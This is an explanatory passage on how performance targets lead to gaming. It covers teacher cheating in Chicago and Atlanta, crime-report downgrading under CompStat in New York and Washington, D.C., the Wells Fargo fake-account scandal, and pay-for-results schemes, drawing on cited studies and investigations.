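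Chicago schools also placed more pupils in special education, where many of their scores did not count, and held some children back before they reached a grade with a promotion test. Teachers spent less time on science and social studies, which carried lower stakes. Reading and maths scores don't measure what pupils lose from this effort substitution.

### Altered answer sheets

Some Chicago teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt worked out how to detect this from the test data alone by looking for classrooms with two signs of cheating at once.

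The first sign that a teacher has changed pupils' answers is an unexpected swing in scores. The class makes a huge gain that year and tends to lose it the next, when the pupils take the test with a different teacher. The second sign is an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of correct answers on many sheets, so that pupils who disagree on most questions give identical answers to six in a row. Those pupils may also get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. An excellent teacher can produce a big gain, but is unlikely to produce these patterns too.

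Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher, because someone who changed only a few scattered answers on each sheet would escape detection. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and became more common in low-scoring classrooms once the city attached penalties to the results.

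Chicago officials later retested selected classes under controlled conditions, which let the researchers check their method. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* introduces this follow-up study, *Catching Cheating Teachers*. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged for suspected cheating, while classes whose teachers it had identified as unusually good kept almost all their gains.

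Cheating on this scale cannot explain most of Chicago's improvement. Maths scores rose by 0.3 standard deviations, about a quarter of the difference between one grade and the next. If teachers in 5% of classrooms had started cheating after 1996, and each had raised their class's scores by a full grade, the city's average would have risen by 0.05 of a grade, a fifth of the actual gain. Cheating would explain even less of the gain if some of those teachers had already been cheating before then.

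Cheating was much more widespread in Atlanta, where state investigators reported in 2011 that they had found it in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They implicated 178 teachers and principals. A jury convicted 11 former educators of racketeering in 2015.

### Gains on the national test

The best evidence that accountability raised learning comes from No Child Left Behind. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) compares states that already had similar systems with states that didn't. The law changed less in states that already had them, so if it worked, NAEP scores should have risen faster in the others after 2002.

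Test-based accountability improved results in maths, but Dee and Jacob found no evidence that it improved reading. The maths gains were concentrated among younger pupils, particularly those from disadvantaged backgrounds. In a companion paper, Dee and Jacob estimated the effect for fourth-graders at 0.23 standard deviations by 2007. That is close to Chicago's gain on its high-stakes test, but these pupils took a test that carried no reward, so coaching for a particular state's questions is unlikely to explain their gain.

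School districts also spent more money in response to the law, so part of the gain may have come from spending rather than pressure. The comparison also shows only what the law added in states without an earlier system. Still, the results by subject fit the earlier studies. Texas clearly beat the national trend on NAEP only in fourth-grade maths, and Chicago's gains were larger in maths than in reading. Jacob suggests that reading depends more than maths does on family and other influences outside school.

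### Effects on college and earnings

NAEP does not follow individual pupils, so it cannot show whether they were better off later. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) traced pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into college and work. It compared different year groups within the same schools, since a school could be at risk of a poor rating one year and safe the next.

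When a school risked being rated "Low Performing", its pupils scored higher on the state test. Years later, they were more likely to have gone to college and completed a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. The higher earnings are hard to explain as score inflation, because employers do not pay people for knowing a school test's format. These findings come from the same state, decade and testing programme in which Klein and colleagues found grossly exaggerated gains.

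In schools that were trying to move up to a higher rating, by contrast, the pressure had no overall effect on pupils' later lives, and it seriously harmed the lowest scorers, who got less education and earned less. These schools had put more of their weak pupils into special education, which removed those pupils from the rating.

Arithmetic may help explain why the two groups of schools behaved differently. Suppose 38 of a school's 100 pupils pass, and it needs a pass rate of 40% to avoid the bottom rating. It can teach two more pupils well enough to pass, or it can exempt five who would fail, because 38 ÷ 95 = 40%. A school with 68 passes that wants to reach 70% also needs two more passes, but only three exemptions, because 68 ÷ 97 = 70.1%. The higher a school's pass rate, the more each exemption raises it. A struggling school would also have many more pupils just below the pass mark, whom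 better teaching could help.

### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

Texas and Chicago introduced several measures at once, and researchers did not choose which schools got them. Two experiments with teachers' pay provide a cleaner test because researchers picked the schools at random.

In rural Kenya, 50 schools offered teachers rewards based on pupils' exam results, and another 50 served as controls (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer 2012, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*). The reward formula penalised teachers for pupils who did not take the exams. More of the enrolled pupils took them, and scores on them rose. But scores did not rise on other exams, according to *Teacher Incentives*, the researchers' fuller account of the trial. Teachers came to work no more often than before and set no more homework, but they held more test-preparation sessions. NBER's summary of an early version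 of the study, also titled *Teacher Incentives*, adds that the gains disappeared after the programme ended.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, got a very different result in government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They paid teachers bonuses based on how much their pupils improved, averaging about 3% of annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of the control group by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language (published version, Muralidharan and Sundararaman 2011).

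The tests contained "mechanical" questions, which resembled textbook exercises, and "conceptual" questions, which asked pupils to use the same ideas in an unfamiliar way. If teachers had only drilled their classes, pupils should have improved mainly on the mechanical questions, but they improved on both. They also did better in subjects for which teachers got no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for this when one kind of teaching makes another easier. For example, a child who reads better can get more out of a science lesson. In Chicago, by contrast, teachers had taken time away from science.

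PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary from a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, reports no sign of harmful gaming by the Indian teachers. Some schools in the same project received an extra teacher or a grant for materials instead of bonuses. Pupils in those schools also improved, but the bonuses were three times as cost-effective.

Differences between the tests may explain much of the contrast. The researchers in India ran their own tests, which included questions that were hard to prepare for except by teaching the subject. The Kenyan scheme used existing district exams, for which teachers could coach pupils. The Kenyan teachers were also rewarded as a school, which gave each of them a reason to leave the work to colleagues. Group rewards can explain only part of the contrast, however, because in India school-wide bonuses worked as well as individual ones in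 the first year and fell behind only in the second.

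## Did CompStat cut crime, or only recorded crime?

The researchers who tested teacher bonuses in India ran the exams themselves. Crime figures lack this outside check because they come from reports that police officers write.

In 1994 the New York police commissioner, William Bratton, introduced CompStat, a system for managing the force by its crime figures. Staff compiled each precinct's crimes and arrests every week and plotted them on maps. At regular meetings, precinct commanders had to explain to the department's leaders which crimes had increased and what they were doing about them. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes these meetings as often combative. Similar systems later became standard in American police departments.

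Under CompStat, precinct commanders use crime figures to see where robberies are concentrated and send officers there, while their superiors use the same figures to judge how well the precinct is doing. A commander who hides robberies to look better therefore also makes the figures a less reliable guide to where officers are needed.

### How a burglary disappears

An officer usually writes an account of what happened and chooses an offence to match, and a sergeant or lieutenant approves the report. Downgrading means choosing a less serious offence than the account supports. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) quotes a police commander in Washington, D.C., on a typical case. Someone came home to find the door open and the television gone. That was a burglary, but the police recorded an unlawful entry and a theft. Both labels are technically correct, but the department's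 public daily crime report lists burglaries and leaves out unlawful entries.

Suppose a district has 100 burglaries in each of two years, but in the second year staff record 20 of them as an unlawful entry and a theft. Recorded burglary falls by 20%, although the actual number of burglaries hasn't changed. The total number of crimes in the public figures may stay the same, because those figures also include theft. But if staff downgrade the theft to "taking property without right", a lesser offence that the public figures exclude, the break-in no longer appears in them, even though the victim has a police report in which every statement may be true.

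Police can also undervalue stolen goods to keep a theft below the felony threshold, or discourage the victim from reporting it. But many reclassifications are legitimate. A witness may withdraw a story, or camera footage may show that the event happened differently. To detect gaming, an auditor has to compare the final classification with the evidence.

Downgrading can put people in danger. Eckhouse recounts a series of related sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood in 2002, which police recorded as trespassing or other misdemeanours. The attacker grew bolder over two months. CompStat was supposed to reveal patterns like this, but nobody noticed this one until he was caught and confessed. A detective then found the earlier attacks in the precinct's files.

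### The dispute in New York

The case for widespread manipulation comes mainly from John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman, who set it out in *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012). Their 2008 survey drew replies from 491 retired officers ranked captain or above. More than 100 of those who had served under CompStat said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports. In a later survey of nearly 2,000 retired officers of all ranks, more recent retirees reported more pressure to keep the figures down.

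These officers were in a position to know, and they had little left to gain from the department. But those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and several may have been describing the same incident. The surveys suggest that manipulation was common knowledge but don't show what share of reports it affected.

Raymond Kelly, then the police commissioner, appointed an outside committee to examine the department's crime reporting. In 2013 the committee reported that the department's own audits found errors in only a small percentage of reports, but that the errors tended to make crimes look less serious. It concluded that this could appreciably affect the recorded rates of some crimes. Audits of written reports also miss any complaint that an officer never wrote down.

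The criminologist Franklin Zimring argued in *The City That Became Safe* (2011) that the fall in crime was real. He checked the police figures against records the police did not control. Health officials count homicides from death certificates, and their count closely matched the police count. Insurance claims for stolen cars fell about as steeply as recorded car theft. Murders dropped from more than 2,200 in 1990 to fewer than 500 in 2009, and the police could hardly have hidden most of that difference.

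Eterno and Silverman can be right about the manipulation and Zimring about the fall. Suppose that serious crime really falls from 100 to 25 over twenty years, and that by the end police are hiding a tenth of it:

Recorded crime at the end = 25 − 2.5 = 22.5

Real share of the recorded fall = (100 − 25) ÷ (100 − 22.5) = 97%

Now suppose that crime stays at 25 the next year but police hide 14% of it. Recorded crime falls again, from 22.5 to 21.5, a drop of 4%, even though actual crime has not changed. Manipulation that barely affects the decline over two decades can therefore account for all of the recorded decline in a single year. The incentive to manipulate also grows as the real gains run out, as in the earlier model of an agent who reaches a ceiling on honest work.

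Zimring's checks are also strongest for murder and car theft, which are hard to hide, and weaker for assaults and ordinary thefts, where officers have more choice about what to record.

Even a real fall in crime may have had causes other than CompStat. Crime in New York began falling in the early 1990s, before the first CompStat meeting, and it was also falling across the United States. The city's fall was about twice as large as the country's and lasted longer, so something local probably helped, and Zimring gives policing part of the credit. But New York had also hired thousands of extra officers and concentrated them in the most dangerous places. One city's history is not enough to separate the effect of the meetings from that of the extra police.

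### Why close monitoring favours quick work

Eckhouse models how CompStat changes what officers do. An officer can idle, do quick work with a certain result (such as arresting somebody for carrying drugs), or take on long-term work that may produce no result (such as cultivating an informant). A supervisor checks on the officer with probability m and imposes a penalty z if the officer has nothing to show. The supervisor cannot tell an idle officer from one whose investigation has stalled.

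Let I, L and Q be what idling, long-term work and quick work are worth to the officer when nobody checks, and let p be the chance that long-term work succeeds. Then:

Value of idling = I − mz

Value of long-term work = L − (1 − p)mz

Value of quick work = Q

Checking makes idling less attractive, as intended, but it does the same to long-term work, because an honest investigation that fails brings the same penalty as idling. Quick work always produces something to show, so its value doesn't change. The table uses invented numbers: I = 6, L = 5, Q = 3, a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 10.

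| Chance of a check | Idling | Long-term work | Quick work | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 5 | 3 | Idles |
| 30% | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | Long-term work |
| 60% | 0 | 2 | 3 | Quick work |

Moderate checking gets this officer to do the most valuable work, but more checking drives the officer away from it. The middle row holds only if the officer strongly prefers investigations to easy arrests. An officer who likes both equally will choose easy arrests over investigations if there is any chance of a check. Supervisors who want more investigations therefore cannot get them just by checking more often. They would have to learn to recognise good investigative work that has stalled, or hire people who care a great deal about investigating.

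Eckhouse classifies falsifying a report as quick work because it reliably improves the figures before the next meeting, and any exposure usually comes much later. The model therefore predicts that CompStat will increase both minor arrests and manipulation.

### Comparing cities

Eckhouse tested these predictions by following 47 large American police departments from 1990 to 2013. Cities adopted CompStat in different years, half of them by about 2003, so she could compare each city before and after adoption while allowing for national trends. The table's margins of error are calculated from her published standard errors.

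| Outcome | Estimated change after adoption | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Minor arrests per year, without New York | +3,559 | 40 to 7,080 |
| Minor arrests as a share of all arrests | +1.3 percentage points | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| Rape reports declared unfounded | +1.9 percentage points | 1 to 3 |
| Serious crimes recorded per year | −114 | −6,370 to +6,150 |

Eckhouse summarises the first result as at least 3,500 extra minor arrests per city each year, or about 12% of the median. That estimate excludes New York, and including it raises the figure to more than 20,000. The true effect could still be smaller than 3,500, because the margin of error reaches almost to zero. The rise in the share of arrests that were for minor offences is firmer evidence, and it is the same with or without New York.

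Rape reports are a good place to look for manipulation. Police can declare a report "unfounded" if they conclude that the crime did not happen, and the FBI collects these decisions. The mistaken belief that rape reports are often false gives police an excuse to misuse the label that they don't have with other crimes. On average, departments declared 6.8% of rape reports unfounded, so a rise of 1.9 points is a relative increase of 28%. In a city with 500 rape reports a year, that would mean about 44 unfounded reports instead of 34.

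Better record-keeping could also increase the number of rape reports declared unfounded, but it should then have the same effect for other crimes. Eckhouse found no significant change in the share of car thefts or murders declared unfounded. Her method assumes that genuinely false rape reports did not become more common just as a city adopted CompStat, which seems reasonable. Police records also showed a larger share of serious crimes solved after adoption. For rape, the extra unfounded reports account for over half of that increase.

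*What Caused the Crime Decline?* (2015), by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, is more favourable. It estimated that CompStat-style programmes reduced crime in large cities by about 10%, within a range of 5% to 15%. The study also covered imprisonment, police numbers and the economy.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Eckhouse's estimates are close to zero, but they do not rule out a benefit of the size that the Brennan Center found. In a city with 40,000 serious crimes a year, a 10% cut would be 4,000 crimes, which is well inside her margin of error. She argues that her estimates are small enough to treat as no effect.

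Both studies compare cities that chose when to adopt CompStat, and those cities may have brought in a new police chief and new tactics at the same time. Eckhouse found no systematic trend in crime before adoption, which makes it less likely that cities adopted CompStat when crime was already rising or falling.

A more serious problem is that both studies measure crime with police records, which CompStat gives people a reason to falsify. If adoption leads to downgrading, recorded crime will fall even if real crime doesn't, so some of the Brennan Center's 10% could reflect downgrading. Eckhouse's finding of no fall is less vulnerable, because downgrading would push her estimate towards a fall. Her result is also evidence against downgrading having typically been massive after adoption, since that should have noticeably reduced recorded crime unless real crime was rising at the same time.

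Studies like these also treat CompStat as something a city either has or lacks, although one chief may use the meetings to solve problems and another to humiliate people. That may be one reason Obed Pasha's research on performance management in American police departments has produced mixed results.

### Washington, D.C.

Washington's police department began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002. In 2025 it suspended a district commander over allegations of changing crime statistics, and the dispute soon became national. President Donald Trump said violent crime in the city was getting worse, took control of the department in August and sent in the National Guard. City leaders replied that crime had been falling since 2023. Several investigations followed.

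The House Oversight Committee, which had a Republican majority, interviewed eight current and former district commanders. Its staff concluded in *Leadership Breakdown* that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had pressured commanders so heavily over the daily crime report that they manipulated it. Commanders described being berated in front of colleagues and fearing for their jobs when crime went up. One recalled reporting a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon. A superior told the commander to call it endangerment with a firearm, which, unlike assault with a dangerous weapon, does not appear in the daily report.

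Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee replied five days later, using the same interviews. *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) reports that all eight commanders said crime had fallen significantly since 2023. Some denied any pressure to downgrade, and one pointed out that a district that hid crime would lose officers, because the chief would send them elsewhere. Another believed that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge, a lesser offence, so the new category had made the recorded offences more serious.

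Each side left out testimony that helped the other. The commander who described the instruction about the shooting also said that crime was down and that they had "lived that", but the majority gave this little weight. The Democrats wrote that commanders had consistently denied feeling pressure to downgrade, although this commander had plainly described it. The committee had not published the full transcripts when the Democrats replied, so outsiders could not check either side's selection.

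Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for Washington, said that her office had reviewed almost 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. She concluded that police had misclassified a significant number of reports, making crime look lower than it was, but that this was not a crime. Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* describes an earlier draft that cited witnesses who said police had deliberately downgraded crimes for years before Smith took over.

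The leaked draft gives limited support to the majority's account of the shootings. According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats, prosecutors found only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified that way. Neither number measures how many thefts or burglaries officers had downgraded.

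The department's 554-page internal investigation report linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, according to The Washington Times (2026). One captain had downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right" and admitted to improper labelling because of extreme pressure at crime briefings. The suspended commander had reclassified 157 offences but said this was for accuracy. Another captain told investigators that briefings under two earlier chiefs had been constructive. The report did not accuse Smith of ordering anyone to lower the numbers. She had resigned in December 2025, did not speak to the investigators, and had publicly denied compromising her integrity over crime figures. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the department put 13 officers on leave in May 2026 and that 11 were still on leave in late July.

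The D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined whether the department would have noticed if its figures were wrong, and found that it probably would not (*The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, 2026). Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol command had checked whether each classification matched the written account, and could send reports back. The department closed the unit and did not replace it. Authorised users could later change the offence on an approved report without a second approval and without the reporting officer being told. The computer logged every change, but nobody was assigned to review the logs.

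Some interviewees told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends they wanted. But the inspectors did not try to determine whether particular reports were false or whether the published statistics were reliable. Weak controls allow honest mistakes as well as fraud. In August 2025, a supervisor told a dispatcher to record three burglaries under one number, believing the three calls were about a single event. The dispatcher questioned this, and the department recorded all three.

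As in New York, homicide counts are the best evidence that crime really fell. Washington had 274 homicides in 2023, and the inspector general's report gives 126 for 2025, a fall of 54%. The Democrats also cite emergency-room visits and gunshot detectors, which are independent of police reports. The FBI figures they cite are a weaker check because, although the FBI uses its own definitions, most of its Washington data comes from the same police department.

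None of this shows how much assault, burglary or theft fell, and those are the crimes officers could most easily downgrade. The Washington Times reported that police data from May 2026 showed killings down 36% on the year but assaults with a dangerous weapon up 37%. Armed assaults may really have become more common. Officers may also have stopped downgrading them once investigators were watching, in which case part of the increase reflects more accurate recording.

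Rechecking a random sample of crime reports, as inspectors in England have done, could help settle the question. Prosecutors read thousands of reports, but their public statement gave no citywide error rate. The inspector general also recommended comparing emergency calls with the crime reports that followed. Callers have no stake in a district's figures, so the calls could reveal crimes that officers left out. The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations but declined to make this comparison, arguing that operators sort calls into broad categories and are not trained in criminal law. The inspector general acknowledged that some mismatches would have innocent explanations but asked the department to reconsider.

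## Why did Wells Fargo's sales quotas turn into fraud?

Between 2002 and 2016, staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, opened millions of accounts and other products without proper permission, even though customers could look up their own accounts. Much of the evidence comes from the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from outside lawyers, and the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), in which the bank admitted a long statement of facts. Neither document is neutral, because the directors were judging managers whom the board had supervised, and the bank signed the agreement to avoid prosecution. But both attribute the fraud mainly to pressure to meet sales goals that staff could not meet honestly.

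### Products per household

The bank's favourite measure was "cross-sell", the average number of its products per customer household. A checking account, a savings account and a debit card each counted as one product, and at the end of 2013 the average was 6.16. The measure once tracked something valuable, because a household that chooses to keep its savings, card and loans at one bank tends to bring in more revenue and has less reason to leave.

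That only holds if customers want the products. Carrie Tolstedt, who would run the bank's retail division from 2007, warned in a 2004 email that a bank that rewarded staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble", because employees would sell accounts that added neither revenue nor loyalty.

Tolstedt and her head of planning nevertheless set sales plans that grew nearly every year until 2013. They divided each plan among the regions, which passed their shares down to branches and individual bankers. Executives called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked managers against one another. Sales affected bonuses at every level, and growth in cross-sell affected the pay of some top executives.

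Bonuses for branch staff were small. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Four extra sales a day over roughly 63 working days is about 250 sales, so the extra $550 comes to about $2 a sale. Few people would forge a signature for $2, but many employees feared losing their jobs. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or had resigned, and those employees blamed sales pressure far more often than bonuses. They had a reason to play down greed, but the small bonuses make their account believable.

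### From pressure to forgery

By about 2010, many customers already had the basic products, and demand for new ones was weakening. Bankers held back accounts opened in December so they would count towards a January sales campaign. They also signed up relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. In Arizona, managers taught staff to sell a customer several accounts on the same day by inventing reasons to need them. These customers had at least agreed to the accounts, even if they had no use for them.

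The goals made the problem grow, because each year's plan started from a total that included the previous year's unwanted accounts. Suppose a branch's customers want 1,000 new products every year, and its goal starts at 1,050 and rises by 5% a year. To meet the goal, staff have to make 50 unwanted sales in the first year, about 100 in the second and nearly 160 in the third. Unwanted sales triple over a period in which the goal rises by only 10%.

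Persuading customers takes time, and some refuse, so some bankers stopped asking and opened accounts in existing customers' names using their personal details. The bank had conditions and checks that should have exposed these sales, but staff found ways round them.

| Condition or check | How staff got round it |
|---|---|
| A new account needed a minimum deposit to count as a sale | They moved money from the customer's other account, or used their own |
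| An online banking profile needed a debit card with a working PIN | They ordered a card and made up the PIN |
| A bill-payment service counted only after a payment | They asked customers to make a token payment |
| The bank surveyed customers about their service | They entered false phone numbers or their own email addresses |

Moving money to make an account look genuine, known as "simulated funding", undermined the bank's main check on quality. This was the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, a clear sign that customers didn't want many of the accounts. The bank then tied more staff pay to it, and by 2016 the rate was above 95%. Simulated funding could have produced such a rise, but much of it was probably real, because suspected cases fell steadily from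 late 2013 until the data end in July 2015, and sales goals eased over the same period.

### How many accounts, and how much difference did they make?

In 2015 the bank hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to search the records of accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015. The firm flagged 1,534,280 deposit accounts as possible cases of simulated funding. According to the Department of Justice, such an account typically received exactly the minimum opening deposit from another account and then showed no further activity. A savings account that a customer opened and forgot about could show the same pattern, so the count probably includes some honest sales. The firm also flagged about 565,000 credit cards. In 2017 the bank extended the review to January 2009 through September 2016 and raised the total to about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts.

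The Justice Department's figure of "millions" is not an exact count, and it covers 2002 to 2016 and includes other products. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* says the full extent will probably never be known, and notes that lawyers for former executives have criticised the methods behind the estimates.

The number of dismissals is more certain. The bank fired about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016, after referring more than 23,000 for investigation. Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail division's former risk officer, told American Banker that this was less than one person per branch per year, and challenged any other bank to do as well. But the total includes only people who were caught, and American Banker reports that executives took steps that limited how many employees were flagged.

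The fraud barely changed cross-sell, the measure it was meant to raise. When consultants working for the directors recalculated cross-sell without any suspect deposit accounts or credit cards, or any accounts that customers had never funded, it fell by at most 0.04 (less than 1%) in any quarter. One reason is that the bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 90 days, so staff had to keep opening new ones. The calculation also did not account for unauthorised debit cards, although debit cards were the largest category in the measure and an unused one could count for up to four years.

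Unwanted products had a larger effect. Executives found that as many as 10% of the products in the measure, or about 0.6 per household, had gone unused for a year. Unused products also accounted for much of the growth the bank advertised. Cross-sell rose by 0.11 products per household in 2013. The Justice Department attributes 0.04 of this to the bank starting to count a money-transfer service, and the rest to products that had been inactive for at least a year.

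Real share of the 2013 gain = (0.11 − 0.04 − 0.07) ÷ 0.11 = 0%

The bank told investors it had achieved record cross-sell. Several witnesses said the head of planning thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. The quotas must also have led to sales of some products that people wanted, but neither document estimates how many, so nobody can work out the net benefit.

The direct cost to most customers was small. Of the accounts that customers never funded, only 1.7% incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. But the bank admitted that it had collected millions of dollars in fees and interest it was not entitled to, damaged some customers' credit ratings and misused their personal information.

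### Why the controls failed

The bank's own investigators had identified the cause by 2004. A manager in the investigations unit reported that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and that staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating. The manager recommended that the bank reduce or abolish the goals and stop threatening to fire people who missed them. Two other banks had greatly reduced such dismissals by changing their incentives. A task force wrote to Tolstedt that December but left out these findings.

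The bank kept blaming each case on the individual employee. In 2013 its chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that it was firing about 1% of the retail division's staff each year for sales misconduct. He took this as good news because he thought it meant the other 99% were behaving properly. Replacements for the fired employees faced the same goals, and with annual staff turnover of 30% or more, the bank always had many new employees.

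Internal auditors made a similar mistake. In December 2013 they rated the system for detecting bad sales "Effective", partly because it found offenders and the bank fired them. A year earlier they had judged the bonus plans suitably balanced, mainly by reading the plan documents, without asking bankers how the plans affected them.

A unit inside the sales division monitored sales and researched allegations of misconduct. A separate corporate unit also investigated misconduct, and Wells Fargo's directors found no sign that the division could overrule it. The corporate unit could establish that a banker had cheated and recommend dismissal, but it could not change the sales goals. Tolstedt controlled those, and Russ Anderson reported to her. Stumpf passed complaints to subordinates and did not follow up. When a regional head discussed the goals with the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told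 the regional head to stop.

The board also didn't know how many employees the bank had dismissed. In 2015, its risk committee asked for the total, but the presentation it received mentioned only 230. Directors learned of all 5,300 dismissals in September 2016, when the bank settled with regulators and the city of Los Angeles.

Investors' enthusiasm for cross-sell made it harder to lower the goals. One executive said in 2012 that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The division later developed a version of the metric that counted only products customers had used, but never published it, partly because executives feared that investors would start asking about past sales.

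### Penalties and the end of the case

The bank abolished product sales goals in its branches from October 2016. It had just agreed to pay about $190 million, and in 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* puts the total at more than $5 billion, including compensation to customers.

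A limit on growth may have hurt Wells Fargo more than the fines did. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management and controls. It lifted the cap in June 2025 and ended the rest of the order in March 2026. By then, all 12 enforcement actions against the bank from the 2010s had ended. The only public action still in force was a 2024 agreement about money-laundering controls.

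Among the executives, Stumpf agreed to a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and a court sentenced her to six months of home confinement and three years' probation, according to Banking Dive. In January 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and two former audit executives to pay $8.5 million between them. All three challenged the decision. Later that year the regulator settled with the auditors for $150,000 in total and with Russ Anderson without a payment. Overall, it collected more than $43 million from former executives. The bank's board had already taken back or cancelled over $180 million of senior leaders' pay.

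### Sears and payment protection insurance

The department store Sears paid its car mechanics according to the repairs they sold and also set sales quotas for particular parts and services. Before the scandal broke in 1992, California investigators posed as customers, and staff recommended unnecessary work on 34 of 38 visits.

British banks sold payment protection insurance on a far larger scale, mainly in the 1990s and 2000s. The policies were meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many banks rewarded staff for adding them to loans. Some buyers could never have claimed, for example because they were self-employed, and others did not know they had bought a policy. The banks eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation.

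Greater attention to profit might have restrained Wells Fargo's managers, because the unused accounts cost the bank money. It would have encouraged more bad sales at Sears and the British banks, where those sales were profitable until the authorities stepped in.

### When does paying for output work?

The best-known success is Safelite, the American firm that began paying its fitters per windscreen in the mid-1990s. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits rose too. Existing workers and better recruits each accounted for about half the output gain, according to teaching slides for MIT Sloan's *Safelight Autoglass*.

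Safelite's fitters had plenty of room for honest improvement. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a business-school case study by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, the chief executive wonders what fitters did all day if they spent only two and a half of their eight paid hours installing windscreens. The new pay scheme could have encouraged careless work, but bad fitting was easy to detect and the company's computers traced each job to a worker. According to Living Economics, a teaching site, fitters had to fix their own faulty work at their own expense. Rushing a job could therefore lose a fitter money.

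Software sales are an intermediate case. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a company whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more in a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million and 10% after that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million is negotiating a $200,000 deal that could close now or early next quarter. Waiting would earn a commission of $10,000, at the 5% rate. Cutting the price to $150,000 to close the deal now would earn $15,000, at the 10% rate. The salesperson would gain $5,000, and the company would lose $50,000 of revenue.

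Larkin found that salespeople offered much lower prices in quarters when they had a reason to close a deal, and that this cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. A flat commission would remove much of the incentive to shift deals between quarters, but Larkin's estimate does not measure how much less people would have sold under one, so it does not settle whether the company's scheme was worth having.

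Managers with quotas of their own can game the system too. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used data from 244 firms to estimate that managers' interest in meeting their own quotas explained 13% to 15% of decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

The software company's customers had chosen to buy, and its managers could see the discounts in the contracts. Wells Fargo's managers saw the number of accounts rise, but many customers didn't know those accounts existed. Bankers also had more to fear from staying honest in a bad month than windscreen fitters did. Fitters were guaranteed a minimum wage, while bankers who missed their goals risked humiliation or dismissal.

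Wells Fargo now automatically emails customers soon after it opens an account for them, so they can spot one they never asked for. This depends on the bank having the right email address. During the years of the quotas, millions of customer accounts had a Wells Fargo email address, a made-up phone number, or the postal address of a branch or an employee's home.

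## Does paying clinics for results improve health in low-income countries?

Governments and donors in poor countries have paid thousands of clinics for each patient they report, an approach called performance-based financing. These clinics could invent patients, much as Wells Fargo's staff could open accounts without customers knowing, so funders usually send someone to check that the patients exist. By June 2017, 32 of the 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had tried or expanded the approach, according to de Walque and Kandpal (2022), in *Reviewing the evidence on health financing for effective coverage*. The World Bank put more than $2.5 billion into such projects.

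Most schemes that pay clinics for results cover care for mothers and young children. In many low-income countries, the health ministry hires a clinic's staff and sends its drugs, and the clinic has no budget of its own. A new scheme therefore brings in money as well as an incentive, and either could improve care. The most informative trials compare clinics paid for results with clinics that get money without conditions.

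### How a clinic earns its payment

The government sets a price for each service. *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda* (Basinga, Gertler and colleagues, 2011) evaluated Rwanda's national scheme, which paid a clinic $4.59 for each birth on its premises, $0.92 for each fully vaccinated child and $0.18 for each check of a child's growth. Every three months, auditors arrived unannounced to compare the clinic's reports with its registers. A team from the district hospital also scored the clinic's quality on equipment, cleanliness and how well staff treated patients.

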